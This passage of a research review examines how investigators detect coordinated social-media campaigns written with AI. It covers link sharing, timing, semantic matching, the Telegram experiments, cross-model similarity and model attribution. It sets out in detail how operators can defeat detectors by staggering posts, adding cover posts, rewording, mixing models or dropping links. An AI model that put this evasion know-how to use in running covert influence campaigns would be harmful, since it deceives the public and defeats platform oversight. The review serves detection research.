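Many groups that share the same links in quick succession are not deceptive. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread* describes 1,390 Facebook pages and groups that spread posts about a doctor's COVID-19 claims, using a limit of 71 seconds between shares. It cautions that a tie does not necessarily show explicit coordination, because the members might simply follow each other and the news closely. *The spread of pro- and anti-vaccine views by coordinated communities* (2025) finds the same pattern on both sides of the vaccine debate in about 3.5 million Facebook posts. In *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, Rogers and Righetti (2025) found that searching for closely timed link sharing identifies media groups, activists and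 advertising networks, as well as hijacked groups. They consider it unclear when such coordination becomes inauthentic.

Operators can also change how they share links. Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting to Mitigation Efforts*, followed one Facebook network for a year as it moved many of its links from its posts to the comments and began mixing in links to respected newspapers, both without using an AI model. The first change hid links from software that read only the posts. The second made the accounts' link lists look more like everyone else's, though down-weighting widely shared links should reduce this effect, since many people share stories from major newspapers.

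Campaigns that exist to send readers to a website, such as networks of fake news sites and clickbait businesses, cannot easily give up links. A campaign that only wants to look like public opinion has little reason to link to anything, and the pro-Trump network that Alethea found posted only short replies. AI agents could also reduce the overlap in links between accounts if an operator let each agent find its own sources. The overlap would remain if the operator gave every agent the same list of approved sources, as the Iranian opposition group in the previous section did.

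### Links across platforms

A link's address is the same everywhere, so an investigator can use it to connect accounts on different platforms. Cinus and colleagues did this for X, Facebook and Telegram. They did not compare text across platforms, because Telegram messages and X posts differ too much in length and style.

Searching each platform separately for shared links exposed 33 Telegram channels and 19 X accounts. The X accounts mostly posted links to Fox News, which is not suspicious in itself, but many also had similar profile descriptions. The Telegram channels favored far-right and conspiracy sites, along with the Russian state outlets RT and Ruptly. The cross-platform search mainly connected Telegram channels to X accounts, while Facebook accounts stayed largely separate. In the combined network, about 1% of the Telegram channels posted nearly half of the links to Russian state-affiliated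 sites, and none of those channels had ties to a media organization.

Cinus and colleagues also searched each platform for accounts that posted very similar text. All their searches together flagged 233 Telegram channels, 764 X accounts and 25 Facebook pages and groups, between 0.4% and 1.5% of the accounts on each platform. Hardly any accounts came up in both the link search and the text search, with an overlap of 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and zero on Facebook.

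They take this to mean that different networks use different tactics. That may be right, but two strict searches for the same campaigns could also overlap very little if each caught only a small part of them. Choosing between these explanations would require a list of known campaign accounts. Either way, an investigator who looks only at links will miss most of what a text search finds, and AI rewording could make the text search less effective.

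A legitimate organization can also easily end up in such a network. All 16 Facebook accounts that the text search flagged had ties to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media company that openly runs many pages.

### Posting times

To use timing as a trace, researchers divide the day into intervals and treat each interval as something that accounts can share, like a link. Pacheco and colleagues used 30-minute intervals in their cryptocurrency case.

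Suppose two unconnected accounts each post 20 times a day, at random times around the clock. A day has 720 two-minute intervals, so the expected number of pairs of posts, one from each account, that share an interval is 20 × 20 / 720, or about 0.56 a day and 7.8 in 14 days. If one operator instead runs both accounts and publishes four of each account's daily posts at the same moment as the other's, this adds 56 pairs in 14 days, about seven times as many as chance produces.

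The signal disappears if the operator staggers the posts. Suppose each account publishes its version of those four messages at its own random time within the same six hours. The six hours contain 180 two-minute intervals, so two matching posts have a 1-in-180 chance of landing in the same one, and the 56 pairs add only about 0.3 coincidences. Longer intervals do not help, because with 30-minute intervals the staggered posts would add fewer than five coincidences to the roughly 117 expected by chance.

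Real accounts do not post around the clock, which raises the number of coincidences to expect by chance. If both accounts post only during the same eight hours, the expected number rises from 7.8 to about 23. Comparing many accounts also produces false matches. Among 1,000 unconnected accounts posting at random around the clock, about 90 pairs would reach at least 20 coincidences by chance. The simultaneous pair would have far more, about 64, but a cut-off of 20 would wrongly flag those 90 pairs. Live events also produce coincidences, because thousands of strangers post at once when a debate starts.

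*Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls post timing "trivially easy to change" and proposes looking at the speed and frequency of sharing together, which it tests on 11.2 million link posts from 16,169 popular English-language pages. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) planted campaigns in real Telegram data and found that detectors of identical text, shared links and synchronized posting fail once a campaign rewords its messages, drops its links or staggers its posts. Of these changes, only the rewording requires a language model.

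Staggering posts does reduce reach for some operators. A burst of early shares can lead a platform's algorithm to show a post to more people, and Giglietto and colleagues built their method assuming that networks need to be quick for this reason. A campaign that spreads its posts over six hours gives up at least part of that boost. An operator whose accounts only comment under other people's posts loses much less, so timing is probably a better signal for campaigns that try to make something go viral than for those that try to look like a crowd, whichever text model they use.

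### Hashtags, voices and links on TikTok

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of traces on one dataset from TikTok, where most of the message is in the video. The dataset contained 1.35 million videos about the 2024 US election, which 362,000 users posted between August and October 2024. The researchers built a separate network for each trace and month, then checked the clusters by hand for signs such as matching usernames and profile pictures. They had no list of known campaigns, so they could not measure how many they missed.

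Hashtag sequences worked well. In August, the method isolated 68 accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order. Every username began with the same presidential candidate's name, the videos had the same watermark, and the accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. In September, the method isolated a different group of 68 accounts, 21 of which had automatically generated names made of the word "user" and a long number.

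This August cluster also comes closest in these studies to a campaign that mixed AI tools. More than a third of its videos had synthetic voices, which Luceri and colleagues sorted by sound into nine groups. They think the operators used various AI tools, probably to avoid detection. One voice product can offer many voices, so nine voices might not mean several products. Still, comparing only the sound of the voices would have split the campaign into nine pieces, while the hashtags linked all 68 accounts.

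Links to one website exposed 16 accounts in August and 33 in September that supported another candidate. The web addresses varied slightly but led to the same page, which offered a free film in exchange for an email address. These accounts used no hashtags, so the search that found the first campaign could not have found them. Posting times revealed a larger part of the same campaign, including accounts that had not posted the link.

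Timing also revealed a group selling both Republican and Democratic merchandise, one promoting stock-market videos, and one asking for donations to families in Gaza. Luceri and colleagues found them suspicious for different reasons. In September, timing identified accounts supporting the first candidate that had shortened and reordered their hashtags, which would have prevented an exact match on the sequence.

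Several traces that depend on TikTok's own features failed to identify coordinated accounts. The researchers linked users who had posted video replies to the same people, or who had used the Duet and Stitch tools to combine their videos with the same person's, but the clusters appeared to be ordinary users. Reusing other people's videos is normal on TikTok, so reusing the same person's videos is weak evidence of coordination.

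Hashtags and links normally come from the operator. But if a model writes the whole caption, it may choose the hashtags too, and two models could choose different ones for the same video. If the operator specifies the hashtags, their sequence would stay the same whichever model wrote the rest.

Luceri and colleagues transcribed the videos and linked two accounts only if they had posted the same words in the same second at least twice. They found 102 such accounts in August and 42 in September. The September accounts put different pictures over identical audio, often in what was probably an imitation of the candidate's voice, so a search for copied video could have missed them. Because the comparison used transcripts, changing the voice would not have hidden the link, but rewriting the script for each account would have, even if every video still made the same argument.

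## Matching posts by meaning when the wording differs

An operator can reword every post, but the posts must still push the same narrative for the campaign to work. Investigators can therefore compare posts by meaning instead of wording, which researchers call semantic matching. In an October 2026 experiment where one model wrote all the campaigns, semantic matching found every campaign that posted its message often but mostly failed on those that posted it once a day. Nobody appears to have tested it on a campaign that mixes models, so any estimate of its performance there must rely on indirect evidence.

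### From similar posts to a suspicious account

Semantic matching relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts. Developers typically train an embedding model on pairs of texts that mean the same thing, adjusting it until it gives both texts in a pair nearly the same list. "The aid trucks never reached the camp" and "Food meant for refugees disappeared on the road" share almost no words, but a good embedding model should give them similar lists. If the training pairs include translations, a Russian post and its English version will also get similar lists.

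The detector calculates the cosine similarity of two posts' embeddings, as other detectors do with lists of shared links, and counts a match if it is above a cut-off. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, who ran the October experiment, required a similarity of 0.85 and ignored posts published more than six hours apart. A lower cut-off would match more strangers who hold the same opinion, and a higher one would miss looser paraphrases. No cut-off avoids both errors, because embeddings measure meaning imperfectly. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found that widely used embedding models were highly sensitive to the subtle edits people make to misinformation claims, even though the same fact-check still applied after the edits.

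The next step is to turn matches between posts into a score for each account. Antonakaki and Ioannidis calculated the strength of the tie between two accounts as

matches / √(posts by account A × posts by account B)

and then added up each account's five strongest ties.

Dividing by the number of posts keeps accounts from looking coordinated just because they post often. Suppose two news channels each publish 3,000 posts in two weeks, and the detector finds 60 matches between them. Their tie is 60/3,000, or 0.02. Two campaign accounts with 196 posts each and 56 matches have a tie of 56/196, or 0.29. By the raw count, the news channels would look slightly more suspicious. In the researchers' first tests, large organic channels did outrank the campaign, because outlets that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts.

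Counting only the five strongest ties has a similar purpose. A big news channel may weakly match a hundred others, and those ties would add up to a high score if they all counted. A campaign account needs only a handful of close partners to score high.

### Planting campaigns among real channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025, a period that included the war in Gaza and the June war between Israel and Iran. The channels wrote in English or Russian and ranged from the Israeli military to Iranian state television. The researchers then added invented channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram, so they knew which ones belonged to a campaign.

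Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Every channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary news posts a day as cover. In most campaigns, each channel also published four posts a day that promoted the campaign's narrative. All the narratives were fictional. Some named an invented organization, such as a relief group accused of diverting aid convoys. Others were vague rumors, for example that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

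Across the 20 configurations, the channels copied one text, paraphrased it, divided their posts between English and Russian, or restated the claim in their own voices. They posted either within five minutes of each other or over six hours. A few campaigns included a link, and a few ran during the first two weeks of the Iran war, when real channels were busiest. The researchers generated each configuration three times, with new text and different borrowed voices, and averaged the results.

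The comparison covered five detectors. One looked for identical texts posted within an hour, another for identical links posted within an hour, and a third for posts in the same two-minute interval. The fourth looked for similar wording, using TF-IDF weighting on words and word pairs. The fifth used semantic matching. The table gives each detector's AUC for nine of the campaigns, each with ten channels.

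| Campaign | Identical text | Links | Timing | Similar wording | Meaning | Campaign channels among the top ten by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, simultaneous | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, simultaneous | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, staggered | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, staggered, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 10 |
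| Half Russian and half English, staggered | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Own voices, staggered, during the war | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 8.7 |
| Vague rumor, paraphrased, staggered | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Same, one narrative post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Vague rumor, own voices, staggered, one narrative post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.3 |

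Across all campaigns that reworded their posts, the identical-text detector scored between 0.36 and 0.53. Most of these scores are worse than guessing, probably because the campaign channels rarely repeated each other word for word, while some real channels did. The timing detector scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted together and 0.42 to 0.54 when they did not.

The wording detector worked better than one might expect. When the narrative named an invented organization, paraphrases still had to repeat the name, which gave the detector a rare term to match. It did worse on vague rumors, and its AUC fell to 0.63 when the campaign had only five channels.

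The AUC of semantic matching rounded to 1.00 for every campaign with four narrative posts a day. The number of channels, the language, the timing and the vagueness of the rumor made almost no difference. At one narrative post a day, the AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for channels that used their own voices. But an investigator who opened the ten highest-ranked channels would have found one campaign channel on average when the posts were paraphrases, and usually none when the channels used their own voices.

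A rough calculation with the scoring formula helps explain this. It assumes that each narrative post matches exactly one post from every other campaign channel and that cover posts match nothing. A channel with four narrative posts among its 14 daily posts then has ties of 4/14, or 0.29, and a score of 1.43. A channel with one narrative post among 11 has ties of 0.09 and a score of 0.45. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that real channels had a median score of 0.14 in the first week of July, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. A channel in the quiet campaign would therefore rank just inside the top tenth. That is enough for a good AUC, but about 20 of the 195 real channels would score about as high or higher.

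By this formula, the share of an account's posts that push the narrative matters more than their number. An account that posted only the narrative, once a day, would be very easy to find. Cover posts on other topics hide a quiet campaign, and they are easy to produce with a language model.

The conditions were also easier than on a real platform. Ten campaign channels were mixed with 195 real ones, a base rate of about 5%. On a service with millions of accounts, even a loud campaign would have to outrank far more news aggregators and fan clubs. The researchers also tested only channels, which publish a lot of text, and not individual users who post a few short replies. In the campaigns where channels used their own voices, the model failed to rewrite 3 to 6% of the narrative posts, leaving accidental copies that may have made those campaigns slightly easier to match.

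### Organic channels that look like a campaign

Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's cut-off low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the real channels it also flagged. Semantic matching flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for campaigns with four narrative posts a day, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign in which channels used their own voices. If all 195 real channels were active, 16.6% is about 32 real channels flagged alongside eight campaign channels, a precision of about 20%. The real channels that semantic matching flagged came disproportionately from some political camps.

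| Type of real channel | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Many of these channels relay the same news agencies or echo the same governments, so their posts really are alike. Anyone using this detector to find quiet campaigns would mostly be investigating particular political communities, and a different detector would single out different ones. During the war, the wording detector flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels (five of eight) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the first figure could easily have been different in another month.

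Similar posts can also come from a channel with a strong editorial line. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) scored six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities on how varied their vocabulary was, how much their posts came in bursts, how many phrases they shared with others, and how similar their posts were in meaning. Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel, had the highest score for similar meaning but the lowest combined score in all six periods studied. Antonakaki and Ioannidis concluded that no single measure is enough.

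That conclusion is probably right, but Rybar is weak evidence for it. The channel writes in Russian, so it could hardly share phrases with English-language channels, which lowered its combined score. The researchers also had no list of channels known to be coordinated, so nobody can tell which of the two rankings was more accurate. The October experiment did have such a list, and its false alarms are stronger evidence for the conclusion.

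### When AI also writes the background

Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated part of the test in TeleTwin, their simulation of Telegram. A language model ran 100 of its channels, each modeled on a real channel's description and past posts. Another 20 replayed the real messages of government and state media channels. Every simulated hour, the model read recent messages for each active channel and wrote that channel's next posts.

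Semantic matching failed on the simulated channels. Its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61, even for a type of campaign that it had identified perfectly among real channels. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 others. It failed because one model wrote for all the simulated channels, reacting to the same headlines in the same idiom, so they already resembled a campaign. Their median score was 6.1, about 40 times the median of the real channels.

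The campaign channels also published more cover posts in the simulation, averaging 45.5 a day instead of 10. Under the earlier assumptions, this alone would cut a channel's score from 1.43 to 0.40, about the level of the quiet campaign. The researchers consider the uniform background a much larger problem than the extra cover posts. They are probably right, since a score of 0.40 would still stand out from the median real channel, but the test changed both at once.

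The simulation also included campaigns that persuaded their audience. When organic channels could read a campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them began to restate its claims in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these channels. No organic channels restated the claims when the campaign's posts were kept out of their feeds. Semantic matching cannot distinguish accounts that belong to a campaign from accounts it has persuaded, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as which account made the claim first.

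TeleTwin is a warning about social media where most people write with AI, but it probably exaggerates the problem. Its organic channels all used one model, while real people use many models, still write a great deal themselves, and react to more than 20 official feeds. How similar ordinary posts become will depend partly on whether different models write alike, as will the effect of mixing models within a campaign.

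### What mixing models could do to the score

Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote all the AI text in both versions of the experiment. Antonakaki and Ioannidis leave the use of several models to future work. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) mixed up to four models in a simulated social network, but they studied which accounts attracted comments, not campaign detection.

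The scoring formula limits the damage somewhat. Suppose, in the same ten-channel campaign and under the same assumptions, that any two channels using the same model always match.

| How the ten channels use models | Score at four narrative posts a day | Score at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all ten | 1.43 | 0.45 |
| Two models with five channels each, and posts from different models never match | 1.14 | 0.36 |
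| Ten different models, and posts from different models match half the time | 0.71 | 0.23 |

With two models, each channel still has four partners that use its own model, and these supply four of its five strongest ties. Even if posts from different models never matched, the score would fall by only a fifth. With 12 channels, each would have five such partners and the score would not fall. With ten models, the loud campaign still scores above 0.44, a level that only a tenth of real channels exceeded. The quiet campaign was already hard to find, and mixing models makes it harder.

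These figures are only illustrative, because real matches are less regular and an operator might use several models on one account. But they suggest that mixing two or three models would weaken semantic matching much less than diluting the narrative with cover posts would. The main unknown is how often posts from different models would match.

### Do different models give similar answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give similar answers to the same open-ended request. They gave 25 models 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to a request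 usually came from about eight models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these numbers need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, which they now describe as a reference for scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as likening time to a river or to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity between models may therefore come from answering the same question. Some effect remained, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

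The 50 most similar answers came from eight models. If the models' answers had nothing in common, all 50 would have come from one model, and if the model made no difference, they would have come from about 22. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the researchers concluded that the models differ but overlap a good deal.

For an investigator, this criticism matters less for finding a campaign than for avoiding false alarms. A campaign's posts all answer roughly the same request, so they should be similar whether or not the models share deeper habits. But if two strangers each ask a chatbot for a post about electricity prices, their posts also answer the same request, and the detector may match them even if they make different arguments. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity is only a modest predictor of whether two answers express the same idea.

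The range of 0.71 to 0.82 cannot be compared with the 0.85 cut-off in the Telegram experiment, so it does not show that posts from different models would fail to match. The two studies used different embedding models, whose scores are not on the same scale. Jiang and colleagues also let the models choose what to say, while a campaign's instructions would normally specify the claim.

Neither study measured how similar people's answers are to one another, which a detector needs for comparison. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asked for unusual uses of common objects such as a fork. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the researchers kept only one model from each of seven developers. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more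 varied, but still less varied than the people's.

This suggests that ten accounts running on ten models would look more alike than ten independent people. But the tests mostly involved listing words or short ideas, which is unlike posting on social media, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. People commenting on the same news story on the same day also write much more similar things than people thinking up uses for a fork, so a campaign would stand out less from the posts around it than the models did from people in these tests.

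The campaigns that mixed Russian and English are another reason to expect semantic matching to keep working when the model changes. Semantic matching found these campaigns as easily as the others, even though translation changes every word of a post. A second model making the same claim in the same language would probably reuse many of the words. However, Qwen wrote both the Russian and the English posts from the same starting text, so it may have kept the same details and emphasis in both languages, whereas two models might choose different ones.

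### How much the persona decides

An operator usually gives a model a persona as well as a claim to make. If the persona largely determines what the model writes, the choice of model should matter less.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four models small enough to run on a high-end personal computer: Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral Small and Gemini Nano. Each model played eight political personas, such as a sarcastic far-right commenter and an encouraging moderate, in 180 discussions from a debate forum on Reddit. Each persona answered both the original post and another user's counter-argument, for a total of 11,520 replies. Another copy of Qwen3 rated how well each reply fitted its persona and political position.

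Olejnik calls the main result "persona-over-model". The choice of model accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in how well replies matched the persona and its politics. When answering counter-arguments, the sarcastic far-right persona scored between 4.5 and 4.6 for ideology with all four models, while a sarcastic but empathetic right-wing persona scored between 3.2 and 3.9. The model had much more effect on the form of the replies, accounting for 38% to 47% of the variation in whether they kept to the requested length and 21% to 36% in a measure of how varied their words were.

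The evidence that the models differ only slightly is weaker than it looks. The maximum ideology score was 4.6, so the far-right persona reached the top of the scale with every model, leaving no room for the models to differ. The analysis used only 32 averages for each type of reply, too few to rule out moderate differences. The judge was also one of the four models being judged. Finally, the ratings measure whether a reply sounds right for the persona, and two replies can both sound right while making quite different points.

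Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found a similar pattern with larger models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and scored 3,473 short accounts of a working day. The persona explained about 90% of the variation in the scores, while the choice of model explained between 0.3% and 2.6%. The persona's share is high partly because the personas were designed to differ in the trait the researchers measured.

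In longer conversations, the models showed the traits of the strongest persona somewhat less at the 18th turn than at the 6th. On a 36-point scale, the score fell by 3.5 points on average, by 5.5 with GPT 5.1 and by only 1.6 with Claude. Two accounts that run for months with the same persona but different models could therefore start out alike and drift somewhat apart.

Roytburg and Ippolito's results seem to contradict Olejnik's. In their simulated network, each of five open-weight models played personas based on accounts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They could identify an agent's model from the words in its posts with 92% accuracy, but its persona with only 33%. The model also affected how many comments a post received more than the persona did, and its influence grew as they added more models.

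The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because picking the right model out of five is much easier than picking the right persona out of dozens. Random guessing would identify the model about a fifth of the time, while 33% for the persona is about 14 times better than chance, so the words were quite informative about both. The studies also measured different things: Olejnik's judge rated politics and tone, while Roytburg and Ippolito looked at vocabulary. Olejnik also found large differences in vocabulary between models.

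The three studies suggest that changing the model mainly changes how a point is expressed. If so, mixing models should do more harm to a detector that compares wording than to one that compares meaning. But embeddings also reflect style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking 15 models to write as a poet made the embeddings of their metaphors considerably more varied without significantly increasing the number of distinct ideas. A detector that compares embeddings might therefore fail to match two posts that make the same point in very different voices. In the quiet Telegram campaigns, channels that used their own voices were harder to find than channels that paraphrased, even though the same model wrote for all of them.

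Olejnik's personas kept their positions and rhetoric very steady across unrelated topics, and he suggests that investigators look for accounts that are too consistent to be human. This could work with any mix of models, but the study had no human accounts for comparison, and many real people who post about politics are also very consistent. Consistency is better treated as a reason to look at an account again than as evidence that the account is fake.

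### A real campaign that may have used two model families

The closest real case is CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites that Recorded Future linked to modified versions of Llama 3. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,646 French articles published on 84 of its sites between December 2024 and December 2025. They also concluded that Llama 3 models most likely wrote the articles, but found signs that models from the French company Mistral were involved too.

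After removing exact duplicates, the researchers found that nearly 10% of the articles still shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of articles from the mainstream French press. This repetition would be visible without embeddings.

One article also contained a ten-point checklist that the model had left in by mistake. The checklist included instructions to rewrite a source article in French, remove references to other media, condemn President Emmanuel Macron and Ukraine's leadership, and speak well of Vladimir Putin. The network's articles contained about a third as many quotations as the mainstream articles and were more negative, especially toward the end. An operator could give the same checklist to any model, and the articles would probably lean the same way.

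Icard and colleagues did not report whether articles from the two model families shared sentences with each other. If sentences recurred only within each family, an investigator relying on that repetition might have found two clusters instead of one campaign.

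## Identifying the model that wrote a post

An investigator who could identify the model behind every post would know when a campaign was mixing models, and which AI company might hold records of it. Current methods can usually identify the model that wrote a long, unedited chatbot reply, but for a post of a few dozen words they often do little better than guessing. They can also only choose among models whose writing the investigator has already collected. It is easier to tell whether AI wrote a text at all, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether an account belongs to a campaign.

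### Telling AI text from human text

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained their detectors on imitations of real people, since they expected operators of fake accounts to imitate real people too. They collected 73,521 messages in 17 languages from 6,326 users of public Telegram chats and Reddit communities. One model read some of each user's older conversations and wrote a short persona. The researchers gave another model the persona and a discussion the user had joined, and told it to write a replacement for the user's message at the same length. They also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which can give AI text away, unless the user habitually used them.

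Two open-weight models, a small version of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B, wrote the imitations. Each wrote with and without examples of how the imitated user had replied in similar discussions. This gave 263,594 pairs, each with one real and one AI-written message.

The best classifier had an AUC of 0.97 on single posts by users who were not in its training data. Other researchers' detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on the same posts.

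The researchers then tried their classifiers on Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter posts that includes the fox8 botnet from 2023. The best AUC for a single post fell to 0.72. Two older detectors had scored 0.97 and 0.999 on data like their training data, but only 0.58 and 0.62 on Fox8-23. A high score on a detector's own data is a poor guide to how it will do on a real campaign. Some of the drop may come from the labels, though. Fox8-23 was labeled by account rather than by post, so any post that a bot copied from elsewhere would count as AI text.

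Averaging scores across all of an account's posts raised the best AUC on Fox8-23 to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. The fox8 bots used an OpenAI model, while the only AI text in the classifier's training data came from Gemma and Qwen. AI text from different companies' models seems to have enough in common that switching or mixing models would not necessarily let an operator evade a detector like this one.

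That is encouraging, but Fox8-23 is an easy test. Its bots are more than three years old, and leaked refusals had already exposed them. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors which do well on it may struggle badly with current bots. Their own data point the same way:

- The best classifier's AUC was 0.98 for the small Gemma and 0.96 for the much larger Qwen.
- It was 0.99 when the model had only a persona to work from, and 0.95 when it also had examples of the user's replies.
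- For posts of up to 50 characters it was 0.92, and for posts of more than 150 characters it was 0.99.
- In Chinese it was only 0.73, while in every other language it was at least 0.93.

### When ordinary users write with AI too

Even a perfect detector of AI text would be poor at detecting campaigns. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 accounts belong to a campaign and that AI writes all their posts. If the detector flags every account that posts AI text, it will find all 50, but its precision will depend entirely on how many organic accounts also post AI text.

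| Share of organic accounts posting AI text | Accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 249 | 20% |
| 10% | 1,045 | 5% |
| 30% | 3,035 | 1.6% |

Better detection cannot improve these figures, because the detector is already right about every account. The top row is close to the share of AI-written posts that Macko and colleagues found in the US election debate on X in November 2024, although they counted posts rather than accounts. The share has probably grown since. People use chatbots to translate a comment, correct their grammar or find a politer way to complain, and none of this involves a false identity.

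A positive result is more useful for accounts that an investigator has already linked in some other way. If 60 accounts keep sharing the same obscure links and 58 of them post AI text, compared with one in ten of the accounts around them, the difference is unlikely to be chance. It might still come from shared interests, since a club of AI enthusiasts would look the same. A negative result does not clear an account, because people can write campaign posts themselves.

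Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically, because the models can mistake real people for bots.

### How model attribution works

Model attribution means inferring which model wrote a text from the text alone. It relies on the model's fingerprint, the unintended regularities in its output. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, distinguish fingerprints from watermarks, which are signals added on purpose and are covered in a later section. Fingerprinting doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but Liu and colleagues note that its conclusions are generally probabilistic.

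The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a list of candidate models and give them all the same prompts.
2. Turn each reply into a list of numbers, called features.
3. Train a classifier to predict the model from the features.
4. Test it on replies to prompts that it did not see in training.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests four types of features separately. Layout features include the length of the reply, the number of headings and lists, and how often each punctuation mark appears. Grammar features cover the order of parts of speech, the variety of the vocabulary and the share of small words such as pronouns. Word features are counts of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, weighted with TF-IDF, which other researchers apply to shared links. Meaning features come from an embedding of the whole reply.

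The main classifier was logistic regression. During training, it learns how strongly each feature points to each model. To classify a new text, it multiplies the features by these weights and adds them up, which gives each model a score s. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of model A = e^(score of A) / (sum of e^s over all models on the list)

If three models score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier names the model with the highest probability.

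In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained embedding models to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a reply. They reached 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would get 20%. They concluded that the differences lie mainly in how often each model uses particular words, and found that these patterns persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarized the text. But these were full chat replies, which are much longer than most social media posts.

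### What editing and shortening remove

Modarres and colleagues tested how much of the fingerprint remains after somebody alters the text. They gave 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT), so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One set of alterations removed 15 words from each end of most replies, then all formatting, capitalization, punctuation and emoji. Separately, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each reply in full, keeping its meaning and approximate length. The table shows the accuracy for each type of feature.

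| Text | Layout | Grammar | Words | Meaning | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reply | 52% | 61% | 80% | 66% | 81% |
| Ends, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 26% | 50% | 68% | 51% | 67% |
| Paraphrased in full | 48% | 53% | 68% | 58% | 72% |
| Paraphrased, then the same removals | 23% | 42% | 54% | 42% | 56% |

Word choice alone is nearly as good as all the features together for identifying the model. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues found, and with the evidence in the previous section that changing the model mainly changes how a point is expressed. Layout matters less than one might expect, which helps investigators because short posts have hardly any.

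An accuracy of 56% after heavy alteration is impressive, but an investigator would probably do worse. Modarres and colleagues apparently trained the classifier on text altered in the same way as the test text, whereas an investigator would have to guess how the operator had altered the posts. The researchers also used only one paraphrasing model and did not test whether the altered text began to resemble that model's own writing. If it did, an operator who passed every post through the same final model would make the posts look more alike, while one who used several could better disguise the original source.

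Short text is a bigger problem. Modarres and colleagues took replies of at least 400 words that had gone through both the paraphrase and the removals, and gave the classifier only 50 words of each. Accuracy was about 22% when the words came from the beginning or middle of the reply and 27% when they came from the end, compared with about 50% for the whole reply.

Fifty words is also long for a social media post. The real messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected averaged 156 characters, or roughly 25 to 30 words. Raw text is easier to attribute than altered text at every length, so a short post copied straight from a chatbot would be easier to attribute than these figures suggest. A 50-word extract also differs from a complete 50-word post, which has an opening and an ending, where a model's habits may be clearest. However, extracts from the beginning were no easier to attribute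 than those from the middle.

### Rewriting jobs and other languages

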